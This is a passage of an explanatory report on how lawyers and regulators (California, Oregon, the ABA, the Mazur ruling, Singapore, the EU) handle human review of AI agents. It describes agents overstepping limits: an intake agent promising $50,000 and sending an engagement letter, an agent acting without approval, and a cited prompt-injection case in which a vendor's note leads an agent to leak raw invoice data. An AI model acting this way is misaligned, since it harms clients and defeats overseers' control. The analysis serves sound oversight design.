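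The first instruction quickly becomes impractical if lawyers take it literally. An agent that sorts 10,000 emails by relevance makes 10,000 decisions. A lawyer who spent ten seconds approving each one would need about 28 hours, so the agent would save little or no time. Yet the committee lists coordinating document review among its examples of what agents do, and never suggests that lawyers should stop using them for it.

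One solution is to read the first instruction more narrowly. Elsewhere in the same passage, the committee asks lawyers to apply their judgment to all outputs "used in providing legal services". Under that limit, a lawyer could ignore an early draft that the agent discarded. This doesn't help much with the emails, because leaving one out shapes the evidence that the lawyer later uses, and the committee doesn't apply the same limit to "decisions".

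"Responsible for" is better read as a duty to make sure that adequate review happens. Support for this reading comes from the next sentence, where the committee asks lawyers to understand an agent's common failures and put "supervision and verification processes" in place, and from a footnote, where it states that competence requires lawyers to supervise "technological agents". The committee also wants lawyers to reassess a system periodically because updates can change it, which partly answers Roberts's complaint that the ABA's Opinion 512 lets lawyers rely on past experience with a tool. These provisions would make little sense if lawyers had to approve each decision anyway.

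A client who lost a case because an agent overlooked an email could still quote the broad sentence in a complaint. The committee could remove the problem by naming the decisions that need a lawyer's approval, as it has already done for court filings.

The proposed rule comments changed in a similar way. The March draft told lawyers to "independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment" on any output they used in representing a client. LawNext covered that draft in *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026). In June the committee replaced that instruction with a duty to exercise professional judgment over "all aspects" of using technology, including inputs and outputs.

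The June wording covers more of what an agent does, since "all aspects" includes its searches and intermediate choices as well as the finished document. But the requirement is less exact. A lawyer can exercise judgment over the sorting of 10,000 emails by deciding how to test it, without verifying every result. The committee kept an explicit requirement to verify legal citations, including those that lawyers give to clients or opponents.

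### Stephens's objection

On July 2, 2026, Joe Stephens argued in *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI* that rules built on verifying output don't work for agents. In his example, a lawyer tells an agent to find the gaps in an opponent's brief, research the counterarguments and draft a response. The agent plans its own searches and corrects itself before delivering a document.

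Stephens asks what the lawyer must then verify. A lawyer who checks only the finished document may miss errors in intermediate steps they never saw, but checking every step means redoing the work by hand, so the agent saves nothing. He adds that a strict rule in California could affect practice in other states even if none of them adopts it, because firms with offices in several states may set up their tools to suit the strictest rule. Other lawyers might ignore a rule they found unworkable.

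Stephens signed the article as director of legal solutions at Steno, which provides tools to lawyers. Such companies generally sell more when lawyers have to do less checking. He warns that strict verification would make legal agents "economically unviable" but gives no figures on how long the checks take or what the agents save.

He also quotes the March draft of the comment on competence, which the committee had replaced almost three weeks earlier. He is right that the proposed comments don't mention agents, but his article leaves out the Practical Guidance, where the committee wrote about them at length. The June revision doesn't resolve his objection, because a lawyer who must exercise judgment over "all aspects" of an agent's work has even more reason to ask which steps to look at.

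The first half of his dilemma is sound. An agent might search those 10,000 emails for evidence that the supplier delivered late, wrongly discard the one in which a manager agreed to the new date, and summarise the rest accurately. A lawyer could then check every statement in the summary against its source and find nothing wrong. The error is an omission, like the missing termination clause in the contract summary, but it happened several steps before the agent began writing.

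The second half holds only if a lawyer must repeat a step to check it, but a lawyer could instead read a random sample of the emails that the agent discarded. If all 300 emails in a sample are irrelevant, the share that the agent wrongly discarded is very likely below about 1%. Reading them takes an hour or two rather than several days. Even 1% of 9,000 discarded emails is 90, and the manager's email could be one of them. But the sample can reveal that the agent misunderstood the task, which reading the summary can't reliably do.

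Stephens also undercuts his own argument. In the first of three outcomes he considers likely, regulators recognise the draft's limitations and add an exception for agents, under which thorough verification of the final output is enough. He had just said this check might be "too thin to protect clients". The exception would make agents cheaper to use but leave the buried errors in place.

### Approval for consequential actions

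A regulator can require a person to approve consequential actions, such as filing a document or sending an offer, and let firms control the steps in between without checking each one. Firms could limit what the agent can open, test its work, and set points at which it must stop and pass the case to a person (escalation). National Law Review's *From Human-in-the-Loop to Human-at-the-Helm* (2026) argues that once AI can act, lawyers must also control "what it is allowed to do".

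Morris gives the most developed version in his comments to the state bar. He thinks "all aspects" is too broad, since lawyers can't meaningfully inspect every hidden operation in software. But he thinks reviewing only the end product may be inadequate when an agent performs a risky task by itself. He would instead require judgment over "material" aspects, including important recommendations and actions as well as outputs. The amount of review would depend on factors such as the agent's autonomy, whether its work leaves the firm, and how bad an error would be.

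For agents, Morris suggests that firms could require human approval before important external communications, filings, advice or irreversible actions. For other steps, firms could use controls such as approved data sources, monitoring and a way to trace statements to their origin. Under his proposal, individual lawyers could reasonably rely on a firm-approved tool unless they saw warning signs, while managers would have to investigate the vendor and set the agent's permissions. Morris filed the comments in a personal capacity, but practising lawyers and vendors would both benefit from a duty that is easier to meet.

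In the discovery example, the firm had fifty deadlines a week and 400 steps to review. If lawyers approved only the email asking for more time, the responses served on the other side and the notice filed in court, they would have 150. That would cut the number of approvals by more than half, but it would cut the work by less because the responses take the longest to read.

California's guidance already supports much of this approach. The committee singles out filings, communications with courts, legal advice and the sending of client data, and for a system's other work it refers to access controls, monitoring and verification processes. However, its demand that lawyers approve "all outputs" and "decisions" is inconsistent with the approach. SB 574 makes a similar distinction for documents, calling for reasonable steps to verify most output and personal verification of citations that go to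 a court. Florida's draft also distinguishes between types of action, but it is stricter than Morris would be about depositions and the negotiation of claims, where approval would not be enough. The proposed California comments give the least support, because "all aspects" does not distinguish a court filing from a search.

This approach also misses calendar errors. Moving a deadline is internal and can be reversed in seconds, so none of these lists of actions that need approval includes it. A lawyer could have approved the email asking for two more weeks and still missed the deadline because the agent misread the reply. Morris's word "material" doesn't settle in advance whether the change needs approval, since a calendar entry seems minor until it is wrong. The firm would need a control for that particular mistake, such as blocking the agent from changing any court deadline until a lawyer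 has seen the other side's written agreement.

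## Can supervision rules written for people apply to software?

Stopping an agent from changing court deadlines is a form of supervision, and lawyers' rules on supervision long predate AI agents. The duty to supervise requires lawyers to direct the work others do for them and to take responsibility for it. The people who wrote these rules were thinking of junior lawyers, paralegals and receptionists. Bar associations have not yet agreed on whether the duty also covers AI agents.

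### How the rules work for human staff

The ABA's Model Rule 5.1 covers lawyers who supervise other lawyers. Partners and other managers must make reasonable efforts to put policies in place that give "reasonable assurance" that their firm's lawyers follow the conduct rules. A lawyer who directly supervises a colleague must also make reasonable efforts to see that the colleague complies. Rule 5.3 creates similar duties to supervise nonlawyers, whether employees or outsiders such as investigators. The lawyer must give them suitable instructions and check their work.

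"Reasonable efforts" describes what the supervisor does, so a supervisor can comply even when an assistant does not. Suppose a partner trains a receptionist, tells him never to predict how a case will end, and listens to some of his calls. If the receptionist then promises a caller $50,000, the partner has probably still complied with the rule.

The supervisor is responsible for the receptionist's promise itself only if she ordered it, approved it afterwards knowing what he had said, or found out while she could still prevent or limit the harm and took no reasonable action. So if she hears the recording on Tuesday and never calls the person back, the promise becomes her violation too. This rule governs professional discipline, while civil liability law determines whether the caller can sue the firm.

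Read literally, Rule 5.3 does not cover software, because it refers to a "nonlawyer" and to "the person's conduct". In 2012 the ABA changed the rule's title from nonlawyer "assistants" to nonlawyer "assistance", which can include outside services, but left "person" in the text.

### Assistant, service or tool

Some legal ethicists apply the rule to software anyway. *Algorithmic Ethics in an Era of Agentic AI Advocacy* (Murray, 2026), an article in a St. Mary's University law journal, describes a "broad and firm consensus among ethics authorities" that an AI agent counts as nonlawyer assistance under Rule 5.3. Murray, a law professor at the University of Kentucky, thinks the existing rules are sufficient if lawyers apply them carefully. But the consensus is weaker than Murray describes. Two months before the article appeared, Oregon's bar approved an opinion that applies Rule 5.3 mainly to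 the company supplying the agent. In May, California's bar put the supervision of agents under the lawyer's own duty of competence.

An example illustrates the differences. A personal injury firm puts an agent on its website to handle client intake, the first conversation with someone who may want a lawyer. The firm gives it the goal "engage a person to become a client", an example goal from the Oregon State Bar's *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (2026). Late on a Saturday, a man who slipped in a shop describes his injury. The agent replies that the firm will take his case and will recover at least $50,000, then emails him an engagement letter. He stops looking for a lawyer, although he has only ten days left to sue. Nobody at the firm reads the exchange until Monday.

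In Oregon, a person becomes a client by reasonably believing that they are one. The firm may therefore owe this man competent and diligent work, even though no lawyer decided to represent him. The promise of that sum probably also violates Rule 7.1, which forbids misleading statements about the firm's services.

If the agent counts as an assistant, the partner in charge should have prepared it before launch as she would a new receptionist, by telling it not to accept clients or predict results, testing it on some awkward enquiries, and arranging for someone to read its conversations. On Monday she would have had to contact the man, because he still had time to find another lawyer. She would be responsible for Saturday's message only if she had ordered it, and it is hard to judge whether she did. Few partners would tell a receptionist to "engage a person to become a client" and leave the rest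 to him, but people do instruct agents this way, and a disciplinary body could reasonably decide that the order included the engagement letter.

Under the second approach, the lawyer supervises the company that provides the service. *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake*, published on the Washington State Bar Association's blog, NWSidebar, interprets Oregon's opinion this way. The partner would have checked the vendor's references and security, agreed on confidentiality terms, and asked which other companies' software the product relies on. These checks are worthwhile, but even if the vendor passed them all, the agent could still send the letter, because the firm chose the agent's goal. A firm that built the agent itself might have no intake vendor to investigate.

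Besides vendor checks, the Oregon State Bar recommends clear disclaimers and an automatic alert to a responsible lawyer, who can promptly decide whether the person has become a client and what to do next. It also tells lawyers to review all of the chatbot's communications and to interview each prospective client before going ahead. A disclaimer would have done little for the injured man once the agent told him that the firm would take his case, and an alert might have brought the phone call forward to Sunday. The only recommendation that would have stopped the letter is to make a chatbot's autonomous actions subject to a lawyer's approval, which the bar considers "prudent". The bar derives this from Rule 5.3 and applies it to the agent's own behaviour, so NWSidebar is right about most of the opinion but not all of it.

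California takes the third approach, which treats the agent as a tool. The State Bar of California's footnote on "technological agents" is based on the duty of competence. The State Bar applies Rules 5.1 and 5.3 only to the people who use AI, so managers must write policies and train staff on tools that run with little or no human direction. The partner would have had to learn when the agent could act without a prompt, what data it could access and which safeguards would stop a bad message. Leaving an agent able to email engagement letters all weekend with nobody watching would not have met that standard.

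These approaches also lead to different results when a lawyer has taken every sensible precaution. Grace Wynn, a legal ethics lawyer at HWG, argues that disciplinary authorities must decide whether responsibility for an agent's violation is personal or supervisory (HWG, *Grace Wynn Shares Insights on Agentic AI and Legal Ethics*, 2025). The lawyer's reasonable efforts protect her if the agent is treated as an assistant. If it is treated as a tool, its message is arguably her own statement, like a misprinted advertisement, and she could break Rule 7.1 despite careful preparation because the rule makes no exception for reasonable efforts.

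California's competence rule, however, may be more lenient than it sounds. Rule 1.1 forbids lawyers to "intentionally, recklessly, with gross negligence, or repeatedly" fail to act competently. One careless setting might not violate the rule. It is less clear whether forty identical promises produced by that setting would count as repeated failure.

California's approach has the firmest basis in the rules' text, because it does not require treating software as a person. Rule 5.3 gives clearer practical guidance, because it ties the lawyer's responsibility to fixing a known problem. A bar could use both. The Washington State Bar Association's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Tools in Law Practice* (2025) covers agentic AI and holds the lawyer, "not the tool", responsible for the work. It also applies the supervision rules to people. In its example, a junior lawyer drafts a motion with AI and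 doesn't check the citations, and her supervisor may face a complaint under Rule 5.1. In Murray's example, a junior lawyer misses an agent's mistake, and the partner must explain not only how she supervised the junior lawyer but also how the firm vetted the agent.

### Where software differs from a human assistant

An agent, like most receptionists, has no licence to lose, so the comparison matters more for junior lawyers, who have professional duties of their own. The State Bar of California tells junior lawyers to use independent judgment when a supervisor directs them to use AI, and not to use it in a way that would break their obligations. A junior lawyer told to promise every caller $50,000 would have a personal reason to refuse. Even a receptionist might worry about losing his job or feel sorry for the caller. An agent may refuse some instructions because its developer trained it to,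 but it faces no penalty for following a bad one. Agents therefore need more supervision, because only the supervising lawyer can be disciplined.

A partner who has worked with a paralegal for ten years has good reason to check routine work lightly. Long experience with an agent counts for less because an update can change it overnight, as Roberts warned about research tools. Oregon's bar recommends evaluating a chatbot at purchase and periodically afterward, and Washington's bar wants reviews "at appropriate intervals". A yearly review would miss an update that arrives the following week. Retesting after each significant change would make more sense, but the firm would need the vendor to announce changes or let it stay on a fixed version.

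An agent can repeat one error across hundreds of matters before anyone notices. A careless receptionist might mislead a few callers in a week, but an intake agent could make the same promise to every injured person who writes in. This calls for closer supervision at the start, although repetition also makes a common error easier to find. If the agent promises a result in one of every twenty conversations, a lawyer who reads 60 randomly chosen transcripts has about a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. A single change to the agent's instructions may then correct the error everywhere. The same check would probably miss an error that appears once in a thousand conversations.

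The main advantage of software is that it can keep detailed records, whereas a phone call with a receptionist may leave only a short note. Murray considers two kinds of record essential. Observability lets a supervisor see the agent's steps while it works, and traceability lets the supervisor reconstruct afterwards how it reached a result. With both, the partner could find out whether the $50,000 came from an old advertisement on the firm's website or had no source. The records are less reliable for explaining why the agent acted, because the reasons a language model writes down are not always what produced its answer.

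Logs also help only if someone reads them, as Anthropic's 72-day delay in finding the false police tip showed. Not having read the log would be a poor defence under Rule 5.3, even though part of the rule depends on what the supervisor knew. The model rules allow a disciplinary body to infer knowledge from the circumstances, and a lawyer who ignored months of available transcripts would struggle to show reasonable efforts.

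### *Mazur* and delegation in England and Wales

American bars are asking how far a lawyer's duties extend, but in England and Wales the first question is who may do the work at all. The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves certain acts, including the "conduct of litigation", for licensed or authorised people. Conducting litigation without authorisation can be both a crime and contempt of court.

In the *Mazur* case, the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys hired another firm, Goldsmith Bowers, to recover unpaid fees from Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart. Goldsmith Bowers's head of litigation signed the particulars of claim, the document that sets out a claimant's case, but had no practising certificate (Crowther, Williams and Brain, 2026, *Mazur decision*). In 2025 a High Court judge ruled that unauthorised staff could support a solicitor who was conducting litigation but could not conduct it themselves,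 even under supervision. This threatened firms that relied on experienced but unauthorised staff to run cases. The Chartered Institute of Legal Executives, which had not been a party, got permission to appeal.

The Court of Appeal rejected the judge's distinction on March 31, 2026. According to the official summary of *CILEX and others v. Mazur and others* (2026), "conduct of litigation" refers to the tasks, while "carry on" refers to directing them, controlling them and taking responsibility for them. A paralegal can therefore perform any of the tasks on a solicitor's behalf, provided the solicitor keeps responsibility. The solicitor then carries on the litigation, and the paralegal commits no offence.

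The solicitor must keep that responsibility in practice as well as in name. It includes the professional duties to act with integrity, maintain proper standards and serve the client's interests. Delegation also requires proper supervision and control, and the court left the details to regulators. The court said that a solicitor sometimes needs to give approval "before things are done", while in routine work the solicitor may only need to hold regular meetings and check a sample of the paralegal's work.

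The Law Society, which represents solicitors, then published guidance suggesting that poor supervision could itself lead to criminal liability. The court amended its judgment on April 22 to rule this out, according to Legal Futures' *CA clarifies Mazur ruling after Law Society application*. Poor supervision is instead a matter for the regulator. The Law Society's *Mazur and the conduct of litigation* now advises firms to keep records showing that authorised people take professional responsibility for key formal steps and strategic decisions.

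Reserved status is a poor guide to which of an agent's actions are dangerous. Starting a claim and serving formal documents count as conduct of litigation, which is a reserved act. Work before a case begins, legal advice and letters to the other side probably do not, although the parties largely agreed on this and the court heard no real argument about it. The injury firm's intake agent and the email asking a supplier's lawyer for two more weeks would therefore probably fall outside the reserved act. Mistakes in either can seriously harm a client, so English lawyers have to rely on their ordinary professional duties to prevent them.

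### The conditions for Garfield.Law

Garfield.Law, a firm that helps businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court, became the first purely AI-based law firm authorised in England and Wales. Dechert, an international law firm, dates the regulator's announcement to May 6, 2025. The regulator is the Solicitors Regulation Authority, or SRA. Its news release describes the safeguards it examined, though it does not set them out as formal licence conditions:

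- The system takes a step only when the client has approved it.
- It cannot propose case law, because of the risk of invented cases.
- The firm has processes for checking quality, protecting confidential information and avoiding conflicts of interest.
- The firm supervises and monitors the system, with closer oversight during the launch.
- Named solicitors are responsible for all of the system's outputs and for anything that goes wrong.
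- The firm carries the minimum insurance that every regulated law firm needs.

Client approval is a limited safeguard. A builder who is owed £4,500 can confirm the amount and decide whether to sue, but may not notice that a claim form leaves out something the judge will need. A solicitor's check is meant to catch that. According to Legal Futures' *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur*, Garfield's founder, Philip Young, said in autumn 2025 that he was the solicitor checking every document before it went out, and that he planned to hire more solicitors if the volume became too great.

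In a television test described in the same article, Garfield prepared a builder's claim in under ten minutes, while a trainee solicitor took four hours. The trainee's supervisor, who did not know who had prepared which documents, preferred the trainee's because they contained more information. If Garfield works at that speed, a solicitor who reads every document could soon become the slowest part of the process.

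### What neither of them decides

Young argued that Garfield's software could not break the rule on conducting litigation, because it "is not a person" under the 2007 Act. That may protect the software from prosecution, but it doesn't settle whether an authorised person is conducting the case. If a solicitor reads and approves each claim before it goes to court, the solicitor is fairly clearly conducting it. If an AI agent picks the defendant, issues the claim and serves it before the solicitor has seen it, the solicitor may have trouble showing that they directed or controlled the work.

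*Mazur* is useful for thinking about that second case, but it concerned delegation to people, and the court's summary does not mention AI. In November 2025, before the appeal, the Law Society warned that the use of AI to make key litigation decisions "remains unresolved" (quoted in Legal Futures, *Law Society calls for urgent SRA advice on impact of Mazur on AI*). The appeal removed the ban on supervised staff but did not decide whether an AI agent can take their place. The authorisation of Garfield.Law does not settle this either, since the SRA stressed that the system "is not autonomous".

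The SRA (2026) published updated supervision guidance on June 12. It lets firms use AI to support supervision as long as an authorised individual stays accountable for the process and the work, according to Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling*. This mostly concerns software that helps a solicitor supervise people. The SRA also warned that it could act against unauthorised individuals who determine strategy or deal with courts and opponents as if they were responsible for the case. The warning is about individuals, although an AI agent with a broad goal might do all of these things.

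People without a lawyer may conduct their own litigation, but the Court of Appeal confirmed that they have no right to delegate it to an unauthorised third party. A shop owner who has a general-purpose agent run a claim might be using a tool, like a word processor, or might be delegating the case to the company behind the agent. *Mazur* does not help much, because its reasoning depends on an authorised person who keeps responsibility.

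Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of the three judges who decided the appeal, has since said in an August lecture in Sydney that lawyers deserve the same sanctions for false material whether it came from a trainee or a language model (Vos, 2026, *Speech by the Master of the Rolls*). But he also said of AI that "none of its work product must be used without human checking", which is stricter than the standard the court accepted for human staff. A lecture is not law, and he was talking mainly about documents. Still, a solicitor who lets a paralegal handle routine court documents and samples them later can now cite the Court of Appeal, but would have no comparable authority for giving an agent the same freedom.

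## Where in the workflow should the human review go?

A solicitor can approve some of a paralegal's steps in advance and check a sample of the rest later. A firm that uses an AI agent can do the same, and it can also set the software to block actions that exceed a limit or hold an action overnight. Each option stops different mistakes and takes a different amount of staff time, so most offices will need several of them in one workflow.

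### Before the agent starts

The earliest option is to limit the agent's permissions. A person decides which systems the agent can open and what it can do there, such as reading a calendar without editing it. A limit like this can prevent a whole category of mistakes, including some that nobody predicted, and takes no reviewer's time once it is in place. But it also makes the agent less useful, since blocking it from sending email blocks useful emails as well as harmful ones. The agent can also still make mistakes within its limits. For example, an agent allowed to pay up to $500 could pay $400 to the wrong supplier.

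The false police tip showed that a list of permitted actions is safer than a list of banned ones. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an arrangement in which software blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones, and sends everything else to a person. This would probably have stopped the tip.

People may not be very good at writing rules for an agent in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes a randomised experiment set in a simulated working day. Some participants wrote four rules for an agent beforehand, while others approved its actions case by case. Among the first 94 participants, the written rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach (actions beyond what the user wanted) than case-by-case approval did. Only 16 of the 94 wrote rules, so the true gap could plausibly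 be anywhere from 10 to 40 points.

A person can also approve the agent's whole plan. In the discovery example, a plan would have included the line "ask for two more weeks", and the partner could have struck it out in seconds. Plan approval is a quick way to find out that the agent has misunderstood the task. It can't catch mistakes that depend on what happens later, such as misreading the other lawyer's reply, and the agent may depart from the plan.

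Batch approval covers many similar actions with one decision. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, traces it to a wish to reduce prompts while keeping individual actions visible. Batching can make some errors easier to see, such as duplicate invoices, because both copies appear on one screen. But a reviewer approving fifty payments at once can easily overlook a bad one.

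### Between the decision and its effect

Approval before action is the strongest protection against a mistake that nobody can undo, but it also causes the most delay, because the agent and everything else in the reviewer's queue have to wait. *Queue & AI* (2026) models this delay and assumes that reviewers catch the easiest errors in the first minutes and progressively fewer after that. On that assumption, a busy office should spend less time on each item than a quiet one, which is hard to reconcile with a profession's fixed duty of care.

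*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets a person edit each action as well as approve or reject it. A lawyer can then correct one sentence of an email without making the agent start over.

Approval does little good if the agent can act without it. *Guarded Commits* (2026) points out that the person who approved a change to a program used to hold the login needed to make it. An agent may now hold that login while the person reviews the change elsewhere, so the change can go ahead unapproved. The paper proposes tying each approval to the exact action and evidence, and having the system check the match again when the action is executed. If an invoice changes from $900 to $9,000 after a bookkeeper approves it, the approval should lapse.

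A reviewer who approves one step at a time can also miss harm that builds up over several steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse. The request should also show the user's original restriction and the data the agent used to make the file.

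A cancellation window takes less of the reviewer's time than advance approval. The agent announces what it is about to do, then does it unless someone objects. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests a window of perhaps 30 seconds for medium-risk actions, which is long enough for someone watching the screen but not for a partner in a meeting. The window should last until a responsible person will realistically have looked, which for a supplier payment might mean the next morning. Even then, the lack of an objection is weak evidence that anyone agreed.

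Escalation uses even less of people's time, because the agent stops only when a case meets some condition, such as an amount above a limit or an invoice with no matching order. Fixed conditions like these are more dependable than asking the agent to stop when it is uncertain, because an agent can make a mistake without signaling any uncertainty, as happened when the agent took the opposing lawyer's conditional answer for a yes.

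### After the action

Reviewing an agent's actions afterward can limit the damage from a mistake and stop the agent from repeating it, but cannot prevent the mistake itself. The advantage is that nobody has to wait for the review. *GoEX* (2024) was an early proposal to let language models act first and have people judge the results. It relied on a way to undo actions and a limit on how much damage the software could do. Without these safeguards, a late review mostly produces a record of what went wrong.

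People outside the firm may notice an error before the reviewer does, so they need a way to report it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a customer shouldn't need access to an employee's agent console to get a record corrected.

Reviewers can reduce their work by checking only a sample of the agent's actions. This measures how often the agent goes wrong but leaves most individual errors in place. The sample has to be random, because a reviewer who picks interesting cases learns little about the ordinary ones.

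Auditing a smaller sample can create more review work. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) simulated a fraud team that could automate decisions only after random audits had shown they were safe. On one set of transactions, people reviewed 27.0% of all transactions at a 5% audit rate, 23.2% at a 10% rate, and 37.6% at a 30% rate. On two other datasets, people reviewed nearly all transactions when audit rates were low, because the team never gathered enough evidence to automate.

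### What should decide the choice

The most important property is whether anyone can undo the action. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort the actions of AI agents into five classes and suggest how much freedom to allow in each:

| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing outside changes | Act alone |
| Restorable | The earlier state can come back exactly | Act, then notify |
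| Compensable | A further step, at a known cost, gives an acceptable equivalent | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| Hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Nobody can recall or make up for it | Never act alone |

Even with an undo button, an action is restorable only if someone saved the earlier state in full, the user can put it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Deleting a sent email fails the last condition. Undoing an action can also cause harm. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a file from a saved copy after a colleague had edited another paragraph, the restoration erased the colleague's work in all four versions they tested.

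Classifying actions is harder than the table suggests. Sufi rated 148 tools with AI help. Only 75 of the ratings matched the pair's own draft list, and most of the others were stricter. A firm that labels its agent's actions in one afternoon will therefore probably get some wrong. A firm can change an action's class by changing how the agent works. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends steering agents towards drafts, trial runs and recycle bins wherever the task allows.

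The size of the possible harm also matters. An easily reversed action can still deserve approval beforehand if a short-lived mistake could injure someone. A doctor can correct a wrong dose in a patient's record within seconds, but the correction comes too late if the patient has already taken the drug.

How soon an error would show also matters. A supplier who hasn't been paid will probably phone, but nobody will call about a tax deduction the agent failed to claim. Errors like that pile up until someone checks the agent's work. An agent that makes 400 payments a day and gets 0.5% wrong makes two bad payments a day, or 40 in a month of 20 working days.

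Finally, the number of actions determines what the office can realistically check. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless recorded tasks, along with 29 in which they could identify the action an attacker had caused. Sending only high-severity actions to a person for review would have interrupted the harmless tasks 1,087 times and paused 9 of the 29 attacks. Sending every change would have raised those figures to 1,895 and 18. The tasks came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so only the pattern is likely to carry over.

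### The arithmetic of review

Suppose an agent gets a share *p* of its actions wrong, and a reviewer who checks every action catches a share *d* of the errors. If the reviewer adds no new errors, the share that remains wrong is *p*(1 − *d*). For example, if 2% of 1,000 actions are wrong and the reviewer catches 60% of the errors, the reviewer catches 12 of the 20 errors and 8 remain, or 0.8% of all actions.

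Most firms have to guess the value of *d*, and a small change in the guess can greatly change how many cases need human review. *READY or Not* (2026) calculated what share of cases a company would have to send to people to reach a target level of reliability. Lowering the assumed success rate of human review from 90% to 80% raised the average share by 23 percentage points, to 76%. At 80%, every case had to go to a person in 311 of the 496 set-ups tested.

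Four hundred approvals a day at 30 seconds each take 3.3 hours, not counting breaks or interruptions. Thirty seconds is realistic for non-experts. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment with 80 volunteers, the median decision took between 16 and 39 seconds, and the volunteers approved at least 24% of the unsafe requests under every screen design.

The value of a check depends on the loss it might prevent. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) compares the expected loss with and without review. In the notation used here, a check pays for itself when *p* × *d* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance of an error, *d* is the chance that the reviewer catches it, *L* is the loss from an error and *c* is the cost of the check. If a reviewer costs $60 an hour, a 30-second check costs 50 cents. If 2% of outputs contain errors and the reviewer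 catches 60% of them, the check is worth making when an error would cost more than about $42. The formula uses average financial losses, so it suits invoices much better than work where an error could lose a client their only chance to sue.

Sampling finds fewer errors than people tend to expect. Suppose 1,000 actions contain 10 errors and a reviewer checks a random 10% of the actions. If the reviewer recognises every error in the sample, they will find one on average, but have about a 35% chance of finding none. If they catch only 60% of the errors in the sample, the chance of finding none rises to about 54%.

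A clean sample is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a reviewer finds no errors in *n* random cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence, or about 1.2% for 250 cases. This again assumes that the agent behaves the same way afterwards and that the reviewer misses nothing. If the reviewer catches only 60% of errors, the limit for 250 cases rises to about 2%.

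Human review can catch a smaller share of errors as the number of cases grows, even if the review process stays the same, and a successful small trial would not reveal this. In a worked example in *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026), reviewers can examine up to 600 cases a day and catch 85% of the errors in the cases they examine. At 1,644 cases a day, they catch only 31% of all errors because most cases go unreviewed. They would have to review 1,451 cases a day to catch 75%.

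Reviewing the riskiest cases first may help. In a simulation in *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026), auditors caught 79% of biased decisions when they did this, compared with 56% when they took cases in order of arrival. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09), but the change is easy to try. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that firms set a maximum load for each reviewer and, when the load exceeds it, slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers.

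### What Singapore and the European Union say

Singapore has published the most detailed official advice on where to put the review. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and expanded it in May. The framework is guidance for organisations of all kinds. It first recommends giving an agent only the access its task needs and enforcing that limit with software, since an agent may ignore a written instruction.

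IMDA then recommends human approval at "significant checkpoints". Its list includes final decisions in fields such as healthcare and law, unusual behaviour, and irreversible actions such as sending communications and making payments. Applied literally, this would bring back the 400 approvals a day. But elsewhere in the framework IMDA describes people approving only payments above a set amount, so it evidently doesn't expect a person to approve every payment.

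Some of the advice is that the system should refuse an action when the approver can't be reached or when no policy covers it. IMDA also suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an action and how quickly they respond. A reviewer who rejects almost nothing may be approving actions without reading them, but it may also be that the agent performs well.

The framework includes the case of Dayos, a Singapore software company that sorts its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review them. An agent handles 60% of requests alone, including password resets and access requests. A reviewer audits a selection of these every two weeks. For another 30%, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes.

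Dayos calls the actions in its largest group fully reversible, which is doubtful for access requests. Waghmare and Sufi class changes to access as hard to recover from and would have the agent ask every time. If the agent gives the wrong employee access to salary records, an engineer can withdraw the access later, but the employee may already have read the records. The mistake could also last two weeks, or longer if the audit skips that request.

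The European Union's AI Act is binding law but specifies much less about where human review should go. For systems the Act classes as high-risk, oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. Article 14 sets a specific review point only for certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits, where two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

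A stop button helps when an agent works for hours, but not when it sends an email in under a second. A company could therefore give its staff every ability on the Article 14 list and still have no one review an action before the agent takes it.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties. For the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, Article 14 now applies from December 2, 2027. The earlier date was August 2, 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, Article 14 now applies from August 2, 2028. Systems already on the market by the new dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. Adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class, according to draft guidelines summarised by the law firm Arthur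 Cox. An agent that only pays supplier invoices is probably not high-risk, with or without a reviewer.

### A traffic-light scheme for law firms

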